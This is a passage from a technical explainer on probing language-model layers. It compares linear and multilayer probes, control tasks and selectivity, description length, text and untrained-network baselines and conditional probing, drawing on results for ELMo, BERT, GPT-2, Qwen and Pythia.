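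They ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that has two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. The training data was 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-made grammatical labels. These are the part-of-speech results for ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
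| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. It can learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The probe could have memorised the real tags, though these results don't prove that it did.

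The probes were also much bigger than they needed to be, since cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not increase selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the multilayer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences did increase selectivity for part of speech, as did the right penalty on large weights.

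More capacity increased accuracy on the parent-finding task. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by a weighted product of their vectors, got 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while the multilayer probe got 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe may be the better choice in such cases.

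Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten multilayer part-of-speech probes. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probes picked up signs of a proper noun and signs of a plural separately and combined them themselves. If so, the probes were using a distinction that ELMo may not encode.

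### Accuracy and selectivity favour different layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that part of speech is easier to read from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained recurrent network on top of the same word vectors. With a linear probe, they got:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
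|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than layer 2 on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. Knowing the word helps a lot in predicting its part of speech, so layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity.

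This is a good reason to doubt that layer 1 represents part of speech better, but it does not show that layer 2 does. From layer 1 to layer 2, control accuracy falls by 6.0 points and real accuracy by 0.6. The gap between them is wider at layer 2 because its words are harder to identify, and that could happen without the layer representing grammar any better.

The reversal also depends on the probe. With the bilinear probe on the parent-finding task, layer 1 scores higher than layer 2 on both accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and selectivity (6.7 against 6.2). The paper describes layer 2's advantage in selectivity as consistent across all probes, but its table contains this exception.

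Selectivity is more useful in the comparison with the untrained network. A multilayer probe scores 97.1% on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's layer 2, but its selectivity is 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on layer 2. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 learned nothing about part of speech from training. The untrained network's accuracy probably depends more on word identity, which the network passes on almost unchanged.

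### Three orderings of the same tasks in GPT-2

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared a linear probe, a multilayer probe and a prompting method that adds no classifier, using the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The prompting method puts a series of learned vectors before the sentence and appends the word or phrase in question to the end. It then reads the label from GPT-2's next-token prediction, using new tokens that stand for the labels. GPT-2's own weights do not change.

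They summarised the depth of each task with a centre of gravity. For the multilayer probe, they calculated it from the probe's learned mixing weights over layers, as Tenney and colleagues did. For the linear probe and the prompting method, they removed all but the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads that mattered most for the task, then averaged the layer numbers of the remaining heads.

| Method | Depth comes from | Order from lowest to highest |
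|---|---|---|
| Multilayer probe | Mixing weights | Part of speech, phrase type, semantic roles, entities, coreference |
| Linear probe | Surviving heads | Phrase type, semantic roles and coreference all below part of speech; entities above it |
| Prompting | Surviving heads | Semantic roles, coreference, phrase type, entities, part of speech |

Part of speech moves from the lowest of the five tasks to the highest, but both the probes' capacity and the measure of depth change between the two rankings. Mixing weights show which layers a probe reads from, while surviving heads show which layers have to move information between tokens for the answer to be available at the top layer. Both head-based methods rank part of speech fourth or fifth, so most of its move coincides with the change of measure.

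The head-based measure can also separate tasks only within a narrow range. The 96 surviving heads would fill eight of the twelve layers, so the centre of gravity must lie between 4.5 (all in layers 1 to 8) and 8.5 (all in layers 5 to 12). Pruning doesn't always move part of speech to higher layers, since it ranked lowest when Cao and colleagues pruned BERT. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should claim an ordering from one method alone, and their results support this.

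They also object to control tasks. On randomly initialised GPT-2, prompting scored 13.1% on part of speech, barely above the 12.6% that comes from always giving the commonest tag. The linear probe scored 38.8% and the multilayer probe 47.9%. By that test, prompting learns the least on its own. But it has the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the worst:

| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Control task, random GPT-2 |
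|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

Their explanation, based on the last column, is that control accuracy depends on how easily a method can extract word identity from a particular network, as well as on the method's capacity. When GPT-2's weights are random, control accuracy falls for all three methods and collapses for prompting. Control tasks are supposed to isolate the probe, because no network can have learned random labels. If they isolated it, control accuracy would be about the same on any network.

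The objection is a reason against ranking probes by selectivity. It is weaker against the ELMo comparison, where the same probe is applied to two layers and the difference in control accuracy is attributed to the layers.

### Word identity and inflection in newer models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied linear and multilayer probes to 25 models, from BERT to versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in six languages. At each layer, they trained the probes to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

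Accuracy on inflection hardly depends on the probe or the layer. In the 20 models with detailed English results, the linear probe's accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.98 at all five depths listed, and the multilayer probe's is usually within a point or two of the linear probe's. A claim that inflection "first appears" at some middle layer would be hard to defend from these results.

Word identity mostly fades with depth, and how fast it fades depends on the probe. Three models show the range:

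| Model and probe | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, linear | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| BERT Base, multilayer | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.599 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, multilayer | 0.792 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.731 |
| Pythia-6.9B, linear | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
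| Pythia-6.9B, multilayer | 0.976 | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.683 | 0.655 |

If word identity counts as readable when a probe's accuracy is at least 0.75, then in Qwen2.5-1.5B the last of these depths at which it is readable is 25% for the linear probe and 75% for the multilayer probe. In Pythia-6.9B, the multilayer probe falls below that accuracy first, at 50% depth, while the linear probe still reaches it at the end.

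Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth. Consistent with this, the multilayer probe scores higher than the linear probe halfway through the network in 18 of the 20 models. But at the last layer, the linear probe scores higher in 13 of the 20. In GPT-2 Small, the linear probe scores 0.530 at that layer and the multilayer probe scores 0.075.

A more expressive probe should not lose to a less expressive one by that much, so this multilayer probe probably isn't strictly more expressive than the linear one. It has 64 hidden units, so it has to distinguish a great many words using only 64 numbers, while the linear probe uses the full width of the vector. The linear probe's weights also come from an exact formula, while the multilayer probe depends on gradient descent going well. The last-layer results therefore can't show whether word identity is encoded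 linearly there.

Selectivity for word identity is low everywhere, at most 0.18 in English. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the real task is almost the same as the control task. "Walked" always has the dictionary form "walk", just as it always has the same random label in the control task, so a probe can learn both the same way. The real task is easier only because "walk" and "walked" share a label. In Chinese, where words hardly inflect, that advantage disappears, and the linear probe's selectivity is within 0.003 of zero at the depths listed.

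The ELMo reversal also appears in these models. In 19 of the 20, linear accuracy on inflection and selectivity peak at different depths, with selectivity peaking later in 15 and earlier in 4. In BERT Base, accuracy peaks at 0.977 halfway up, but selectivity rises until the last layer because the control task keeps getting harder.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues think it is a mistake to hold probes back at all. Their argument starts from the log loss of a probe q, which splits into two parts:

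loss of q = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label T that remains after the best possible prediction from the representation R. The other term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones and is never negative. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in R, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, whether the representation encodes the task or the probe learned it is a false choice, because we find out what R contains by training a probe to predict T from it.

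They also criticise control tasks for three reasons. First, a control task removes ambiguity, since "love" always gets the same label, when in English it can be a noun or a verb. Second, the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which has little to do with language. Third, selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. On the names ending in -s, they reply that the multilayer probe was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must have decoded ELMo incorrectly more often.

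A perfect probe on whole sentences could not show where a concept first appears, because every layer contains the same information and the probe would perform equally well on all of them. Pimentel and colleagues say that such a probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation. They end by asking for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

Usable information is defined relative to a probe family, so the linear and multilayer curves measure different quantities, and the linear curve is not a poor estimate of the multilayer one. Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the best available probe still applies within a family. An undertrained linear probe, for example, would underestimate how much information a linear probe can extract. But the definition doesn't determine which family to choose.

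### Why linear probes have a special claim

Alain and Bengio used linear probes because a classifier's last step is linear, but that reason doesn't apply when probing a language model for part of speech. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar earlier objection.

A better reason to use a linear probe is that, as Elhage and colleagues describe, each attention head and feedforward block also starts by applying a linear map to the residual stream (after a normalising step in most models). If a linear probe can read a concept, the next layer can pick it up with one matrix multiplication. The rest of the network may be unable to use a concept that only a large multilayer probe can find.

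The linear family is therefore a natural choice, but not the only one. A feedforward block applies a linear map, a nonlinear step and a second linear map, so it has the same form as a probe with one hidden layer. Layer 2 of the toy network computes XOR this way. Attention scores aren't linear either, because they multiply the vectors at two positions together. A linear probe's curve shows what the next layer can read directly, while the curve from a one-hidden-layer probe is closer to what the next layer can compute.

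### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* argues against choosing a probe by accuracy or simplicity alone. Choosing by accuracy leads back to the flat curve, and choosing by simplicity gives an equally odd result. The paper compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which record only which word is present. The one-hot vectors did better under the tightest limits on the probe, because a very simple probe can't use much beyond word identity, and a one-hot vector provides that in the easiest form to use.

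The paper's proposal is to train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For linear probes, one measure of complexity is the nuclear norm of the weight matrix W, which is the sum of its singular values. Each probe minimises

−Σ log p(correct label) + λ · (nuclear norm of W)

and raising λ gives a simpler probe. For multilayer probes, the measure is how well the same architecture can fit its training data after someone has shuffled the labels.

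On part-of-speech tagging, one-hot vectors and fastText's context-free word vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. The paper attributes this to how easy the task is, since giving each word its most common tag is already 86% accurate in English. BERT did better on full dependency parsing, which requires the structure of the whole sentence. In English, its area under the frontier was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText.

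The same plots could compare layers of one model, but the nuclear norm of a probe's weights depends on the scale of the layer's activations. If one layer's activations are twice as large as another's, its probe can make the same predictions with weights half the size and will look simpler. Scale can vary a lot. For example, Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rescaling every layer to the same variance before fitting the probes removes most of the problem.

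### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort into one number, the description length. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. The message is short if the activations make the labels easy to predict.

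In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in S blocks. The t₁ labels in the first block go without any help from a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. If a probe needs many examples before it predicts well, its early mistakes count against it.

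In an invented case, 1,000 examples with two equally common labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The probe at layer A needs 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per label on the last three blocks, and the probe at layer B needs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

- Layer A: 100 + 100 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.3 = 460 bits
- Layer B: 100 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.3 + 600 × 0.3 = 380 bits

Both probes finish with the same loss, so a standard curve would show no difference between the layers. The description length is shorter for layer B, which shows that the label is easier to learn from that layer.

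Cao and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit the probe's parameters, at one bit per mask value. By that count, their subnetwork probe needed only 72 bits to do well on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing, one for each of BERT's 72 main weight matrices. The count leaves out the classification head, so it understates the probe's size. *Pareto Probing* points out that codes of this general type depend on prior assumptions about which probes are simple, and that someone could choose those assumptions to favour a preferred probe. The online code avoids counting parameters, but its result still depends on the probe family, the block sizes and how training goes. It measures how easily a particular learner can pick up the label, so researchers still have to choose the learner.

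### Running several capacities

Since no single capacity is right for every purpose, it makes sense to run several and report how the layer changes. A reasonable set is a low-rank linear probe, a full linear probe and a multilayer probe with one hidden layer. For the comparison to mean anything, each family should contain the one before it. Li and Subramani's 64-unit probe didn't contain their linear probe, but adding a direct linear path fixes this:

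scores = W₀h + W₂ max(0, W₁h)

If W₂ is zero, the probe is an ordinary linear probe, so if it fits the training data much worse than the linear probe does, its training probably failed. All the probes should use the same loss function and data splits. The weight penalty should be tuned separately at each layer on validation data, because a fixed penalty is stricter where activations are small.

The main result is the set of curves, plus the gap between them at each layer, meaning the multilayer probe's score minus the linear probe's. What the gap suggests depends on the height of the curves:

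| Linear | Multilayer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The label is linearly decodable at this layer |
| Low | High | The ingredients are there, but something still has to combine them |
| Low | Low | Neither probe can read the label, which may still be present |
| High | Low | The multilayer probe has failed and needs retraining |

The multilayer probe may score well above the linear probe at one layer, with the gap closing a few layers later. If the gap closes because the linear score has risen, the layers in between have probably made the label easier to read, and each probe has its own onset layer to report. If it closes because the multilayer score has fallen, the network is losing the information or making it harder to extract.

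In Li and Subramani's results for word identity, the gaps from the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the end are −0.05, 0.16, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.13, which suggests that the middle layers still encode the word but that recovering it takes a nonlinear probe. In Pythia-6.9B the gaps are 0.00, −0.04, −0.04, −0.15 and −0.12, and the negative values reflect the 64-unit probe more than the model.

Li and Subramani define the gap as a difference in selectivity, which can have the opposite sign to the difference in accuracy. Halfway through BERT Base, the multilayer probe's accuracy on word identity is 0.14 higher than the linear probe's, but its selectivity is 0.07 lower because it is also much better at the control task. Plotting the gap in accuracy or log loss on the real task, with each probe's control accuracy as a separate curve, is clearer. The same probes should also run on a randomly initialised copy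 of the model. If the multilayer probe has the same lead over the linear one there, the gap may have nothing to do with what the model learned.

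## Subtracting what the words and earlier layers already give

A probe can beat chance without using anything the network has computed. At layer 0, the vector for a word comes from a lookup table, so it is the same in every sentence except for any position information. If a probe scores well there, the label can be predicted from the word itself. Later layers only add to this vector, so a probe at layer 10 may still be relying on the word's identity. Researchers try to correct for this by subtracting a baseline. In one 12-layer model, the choice of baseline moves the best layer from 1 to 10.

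### What the text gives away

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that giving each word its most common tag gets 89.9% of part-of-speech tags right. A probe on word vectors filled with random numbers got 90.2%. Random vectors contain no information about grammar, but each word has its own vector, so the probe can learn which tag goes with which vector.

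Layer 0 is a fair baseline only if the probe reads the word the label is about. Many probes on newer models instead read the last token of a text. At layer 0, that token's vector represents only the token itself, often a full stop, so the probe will score near chance even if the other words are enough to predict the label. The score then jumps once attention has copied information about those words into the last token's vector, although the network may only have collected that information.

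A bag of words is a better baseline here. It records how often each word occurs, ignoring order, and a simple classifier predicts the label from the counts. The common TF-IDF version gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used a TF-IDF baseline on questions labelled by the kind of thinking they call for. It classified 73% of them correctly, against 16.7% for chance. According to the paper, this explains why its probes beat chance at the first layers.

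Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed text baselines for several well-known probing results. These are some of the accuracies:

| Label | Text baseline | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a chatbot's user | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender of a chatbot's user | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Othello squares: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |

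The wording of the conversations explains nearly all of the score for the user's age and gender. As Garg points out, the model may still represent its users, because language models playing users wrote these conversations to reveal those attributes.

In the board game Othello, players flip each other's discs. The baseline includes who placed each disc but not which discs have since flipped. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, while a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" does much better, so only the second result is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

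The gap between TF-IDF and probes varies just as much for labels closer to safety monitoring. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For toxicity, TF-IDF reached 0.90 and the probes 0.93 to 0.95. For sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" counts as positive, TF-IDF reached 0.83 and the probes 0.97. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), TF-IDF on the model's responses came within 0.08 of the activation probes in every comparison and within 0.03 for one of the two models.

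The words in a query don't always explain a probe's score, though. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a query calls for, then tested the probes on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes beat a bag-of-words baseline by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the label.

A text baseline is one number for the whole network, so subtracting it lowers every point on the layer curve by the same amount. This doesn't change the peak layer or the layer with the largest gain, but it can change the onset layer. In the invented curve used earlier, accuracy first rises above chance at layer 1, but if a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.85 on the same texts, the first layer to exceed that baseline would be layer 4.

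### Untrained networks

An untrained network has a different score at each layer, so subtracting it can change the shape of the curve. Zhang and Bowman compared a trained bidirectional language model with an untrained one, both made of recurrent layers. They trained multilayer probes for part of speech on either all of the labelled sentences or 1% of them:

| Network and probe data | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
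|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all data | 90.2% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Trained, all data | 90.6% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Untrained, 1% of data | 79.1% | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Trained, 1% of data | 89.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

With all the data, even the untrained network peaks at layer 1 and has its largest gain there. Zhang and Bowman suspected that its layers mix in neighbouring words and that the probe memorises which combinations go with which tags. Two results support this. With 1% of the data, the probe has much less to memorise from, and the untrained network does worse than the most-common-tag rule (81.8%). When they probed for the identity of neighbouring words, the untrained network beat every trained one.

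With all the data, layers 1 and 2 of the trained network score almost the same. Its margin over the untrained network is larger at layer 2 (6.4 points) than at layer 1 (3.0), mostly because the untrained network scores lower at layer 2. Subtracting the untrained scores therefore makes layer 2 appear to be where training mattered most, much as ELMo's second layer looked better on selectivity because the control task got harder.

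Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found that random sentence encoders do best on tasks that mostly depend on particular words. They suggested that these tasks include word content, tense, subject number and object number. Jawahar and colleagues counted the last three as semantic tasks when they argued that BERT's upper layers encode meaning.

The choice of which weights to randomise determines what the baseline measures. If all the weights are random, including the embeddings, it measures what a probe can extract from the architecture and arbitrary word codes. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above, so comparing this baseline with the trained model isolates what training added to those layers. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tried both versions on 247 tasks. Both did better than always guessing the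 most common label, but far worse than the trained models.

A single random network is also a noisy baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared the trained model against the range of scores from 100 random copies. In one experiment, a probe on the embeddings already predicted spatial information far better than guessing (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction). By the final layers, the trained model also clearly outscored the random copies. Changing the baseline from guessing to untrained networks therefore moves the onset from layer 0 to a later layer.

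Random networks may also be too strong a baseline for word-based labels. When Li and Subramani probed training checkpoints of two large models, accuracy at predicting a word's dictionary form was highest at the early checkpoints and tended to fall as training went on. An untrained network may therefore preserve words better than the trained one, so subtracting its score can remove more than the trained layer got from the words.

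### Conditional probing

Subtracting the embedding's score has a similar problem. Suppose that 90 of 100 words can have only one tag and the other 10 have two equally likely tags. A probe on the embeddings gets the 90 right and half of the 10, for a total of 95. Suppose also that a later layer no longer encodes which word it is but does encode the correct tag for all 10 ambiguous words, and that a probe on this layer gets 30 of the other 90 right by guessing. The probe scores 40, which is 55 points below the baseline, even though the layer contains the information that the embedding lacks.

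Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the probe both vectors. If B is the baseline, R is the layer and [B; R] is the two vectors joined end to end, then

conditional score = score([B; R]) − score(B)

In the example, a probe that combines the two gets all 100 right, so the conditional score is 100 − 95 = 5 points. This score counts what the layer adds without subtracting anything for what it has dropped.

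If the score is the negative log loss, both kinds of subtraction estimate differences in usable information. In the notation introduced earlier, where H_V(Y | R) is the uncertainty about label Y that remains for the best probe in family V:

- plain subtraction: H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)
- conditional probing: H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The conditional score minus the plain one is H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R). This difference measures how much the embedding adds once the probe has the layer, which is how much of the embedding's information about Y the layer has lost or made unreadable to this kind of probe.

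They used this to settle a question about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that its first recurrent layer looks better for part of speech only because the word is easier to identify there. Using linear probes and ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, Hewitt and colleagues got these results, in bits:

| Label | Plain, layer 1 | Plain, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
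| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the subtraction shrinks layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of the lead came from word information that a probe can no longer read from layer 2. Layer 1 still leads, whereas layer 2 was well ahead when measured by selectivity.

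Conditional probing also explains why part of speech becomes less readable in RoBERTa's later layers. The part-of-speech information already in the embedding declines, while the information the embedding lacks lasts into much deeper layers. Conditioning also makes the layers look more alike for grammatical relations. It hardly changes the curves for named entities and sentiment, so it matters most for labels that depend heavily on the word itself.

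### Four best layers from one BERT

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, also varied the baseline, using either the embedding, which they call global, or the previous layer, which they call local. Combining these baselines with plain and conditional subtraction gives four measures.

One study trained a probe with 64 hidden units on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences and averaging accuracy over ten random seeds. The researchers then split the test words by whether each had its most frequent tag. "Love" as a noun might fall in one group and "love" as a verb in the other. They expected accuracy on the less frequent tags to peak in deeper layers, since the probe needs context to get them right.

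These are the layers where each measure is highest in English BERT. Acc(i) is the accuracy at layer i, and Acc([i; 0]) is the accuracy with layers i and 0 joined:

| Measure | Formula | Most frequent tags | Other tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, plain | Acc(i) − Acc(0) | 4 | 7 |
| Global, conditional | Acc([i; 0]) − Acc(0) | 10 | 8 |
| Local, plain | Acc(i) − Acc(i − 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Local, conditional | Acc([i; i − 1]) − Acc(i − 1) | 1 | 1 |

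For the most frequent tags, the best layer is 4, 10, 2 or 1 depending on the measure, even though the model, data and type of probe are the same. The first measure subtracts a constant, so it always peaks at the same layer as ordinary accuracy. The third is the largest-gain rule. The measure also changes which group of tags peaks first. Less frequent tags peak three layers later than the most frequent ones on the first measure, but two layers earlier on the second.

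The jump from 4 to 10 is probably weak evidence about BERT. A table of each word's most common tag would get every word in the first group right, so context can add little. Accuracy starts high and rises only slightly, so a small bump in the curve can determine where it peaks.

The local measures favour the first layers because context first becomes available there. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features these tasks need may be shallower than the middle-layer peaks suggest. That seems plausible, but none of the four formulas includes an untrained network as a baseline. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network also gained 3.5 points at its first layer, so some of the early gain may come from collecting neighbouring words.

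Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated the experiment with separate BERT models for Czech, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They also probed for a word's grammatical parent and grandparent, expecting the grandparent to come later. Counting the seven languages in their tables gives:

| Measure | Less frequent tags deeper / same / earlier | Grandparent deeper / same / earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Global, plain | 7 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
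| Global, conditional | 3 / 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Local, plain | 0 / 2 / 5 | 2 / 3 / 2 |
| Local, conditional | 0 / 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 / 2 |

Only one ordering holds in all seven languages, and the local measures contradict it. For the most frequent tags, the global conditional peak ranges from layer 3 in Turkish to layer 11 in Swedish. The models also differ in their training data and other details, so the paper does not attribute these differences to the languages.

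A peak leaves out most of the curve, so the researchers also calculated each layer's share of the total local conditional gain, counting negative gains as zero. On average, the first three layers provide 67% of the gain for parents and 61% for grandparents. These averages fit the expected order, but the results for some languages do not. For the two groups of tags, the first three layers provide 76% and 77%.

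Local measures also count information as new when one layer drops it and a later layer recovers it from elsewhere in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues' expected layer avoids this problem because each of its probes also uses all the earlier layers. The paper suggests running the local measures in reverse order to see what each layer loses.

### How long word identity lasts

In current models, words remain readable beyond the first few layers, so a late peak can still have these problems. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to produce text embeddings. At each layer, a linear probe mapped the activation back towards the model's input embeddings and picked the closest token in the vocabulary.

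Tokens were easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Li and Subramani's linear probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern. Rizwan and colleagues allow their probe to change the vector only slightly, so the low point may partly reflect a change in how the network encodes tokens.

They also tested whether vectors follow wording or meaning, using sets of three sentences. In one set, the first sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building, the second paraphrases it, and the third repeats the first but changes "inside" to "outside". A layer passes if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. Failures occurred throughout the models. They were most frequent in the middle layers, where tokens were also hardest to identify, and became less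 common in later layers. Wording can therefore still shape the vector even when the score on word identity is low.

For a concept with strong lexical cues, such as toxicity, a probe may use the words themselves at almost any layer. Its accuracy could then dip in the middle layers and recover later only because word identity becomes harder and then easier to decode, and the recovery could look like a second stage of processing. Plotting a token-identity curve from the same positions would help check this. If the two curves rise and fall together, the concept's curve is weak evidence about where the network computes anything. Conditioning on the embedding helps when the relevant word is at the probed position. When the label depends on words elsewhere in the text, the baseline input needs to be the bag of words instead.

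### Which baseline to use, and when subtraction misleads

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Does the layer predict the label better than the word alone? | Layer 0 at the same position |
| Does it do better than the vocabulary of the whole text? | Bag of words |
| Did training make the label easier to read here? | The same layer in several untrained copies |
| Does the layer add anything to the word? | Layer 0, joined to the layer |
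| Does the layer add anything to the one before it? | The previous layer, joined to the layer |

Conditional probing on the embedding or the bag of words is usually the best way to start looking for the first layer that adds information about a concept beyond what the words give. Running the same procedure on untrained copies of the model then shows how much of the gain comes from the architecture alone.

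Differences between scores become hard to interpret when the baseline is already high. Garg proposes dividing by the headroom, which is the gap between the baseline and the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

Comparing the gain with the headroom helps when datasets differ. Garg trained small transformers to combine results from several studies, then changed the kind of data. The conditional gain in R² for one quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probe recovered about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation became much worse.

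Dividing by the headroom doesn't move the peak within one dataset, since every layer has the same headroom. The result also becomes unstable when the headroom is very small. For the user's age, where the text baseline is 0.98, a probe with an accuracy of 0.98 recovers 11% of the headroom and one with 0.96 recovers −78%. In such cases it is better to report the raw scores and say that the question can't be answered with this dataset.

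Joining two vectors also doubles the probe's input. An ideal probe could ignore the extra numbers, so conditional scores should never be negative or fall below plain ones, but a real probe with limited data may overfit. In the ELMo results, the conditional score for sentiment at layer 1 is 0.17 bits and the plain one is 0.18, which ideal probes could not produce. That gap is tiny, but so are many of the differences between neighbouring layers. Counting negative gains as zero, as in the shares above, adds to the error because it keeps upward noise in the total and removes downward noise.

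Hewitt and colleagues pad the baseline with zeros so that both probes have the same input size. But weights on zeros have no effect, so the padding gives the baseline no extra room to overfit. A stricter comparison would pad the baseline with the layer's own vectors, shuffled between examples. The two probes would then have the same size and similar inputs, but only one would have the right vector for each example.

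A nonlinear probe can also combine information from the baseline and the layer. If the baseline holds bit a and the layer holds only bit b, the probe can compute a XOR b, as in the toy network. Conditional probing would then measure a full bit of information from the layer about the label, even though no probe could read the label from the layer alone. Probing the layer alone as well would reveal this.

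## Choosing labels, data, token positions and training objective

Changing the label can move the onset layer even if the network, the type of probe and the baseline stay the same. It can also make a concept that seemed nonlinear look linear. The clearest example comes from work in 2022 and 2023 on a network that predicts moves in Othello. The network is tiny by current standards, but researchers know the exact state of the board after every move and can label it however they like.

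### Black or white, mine or theirs

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model to predict legal next moves in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token, and the input never included the board. They then probed every layer for whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A linear probe misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

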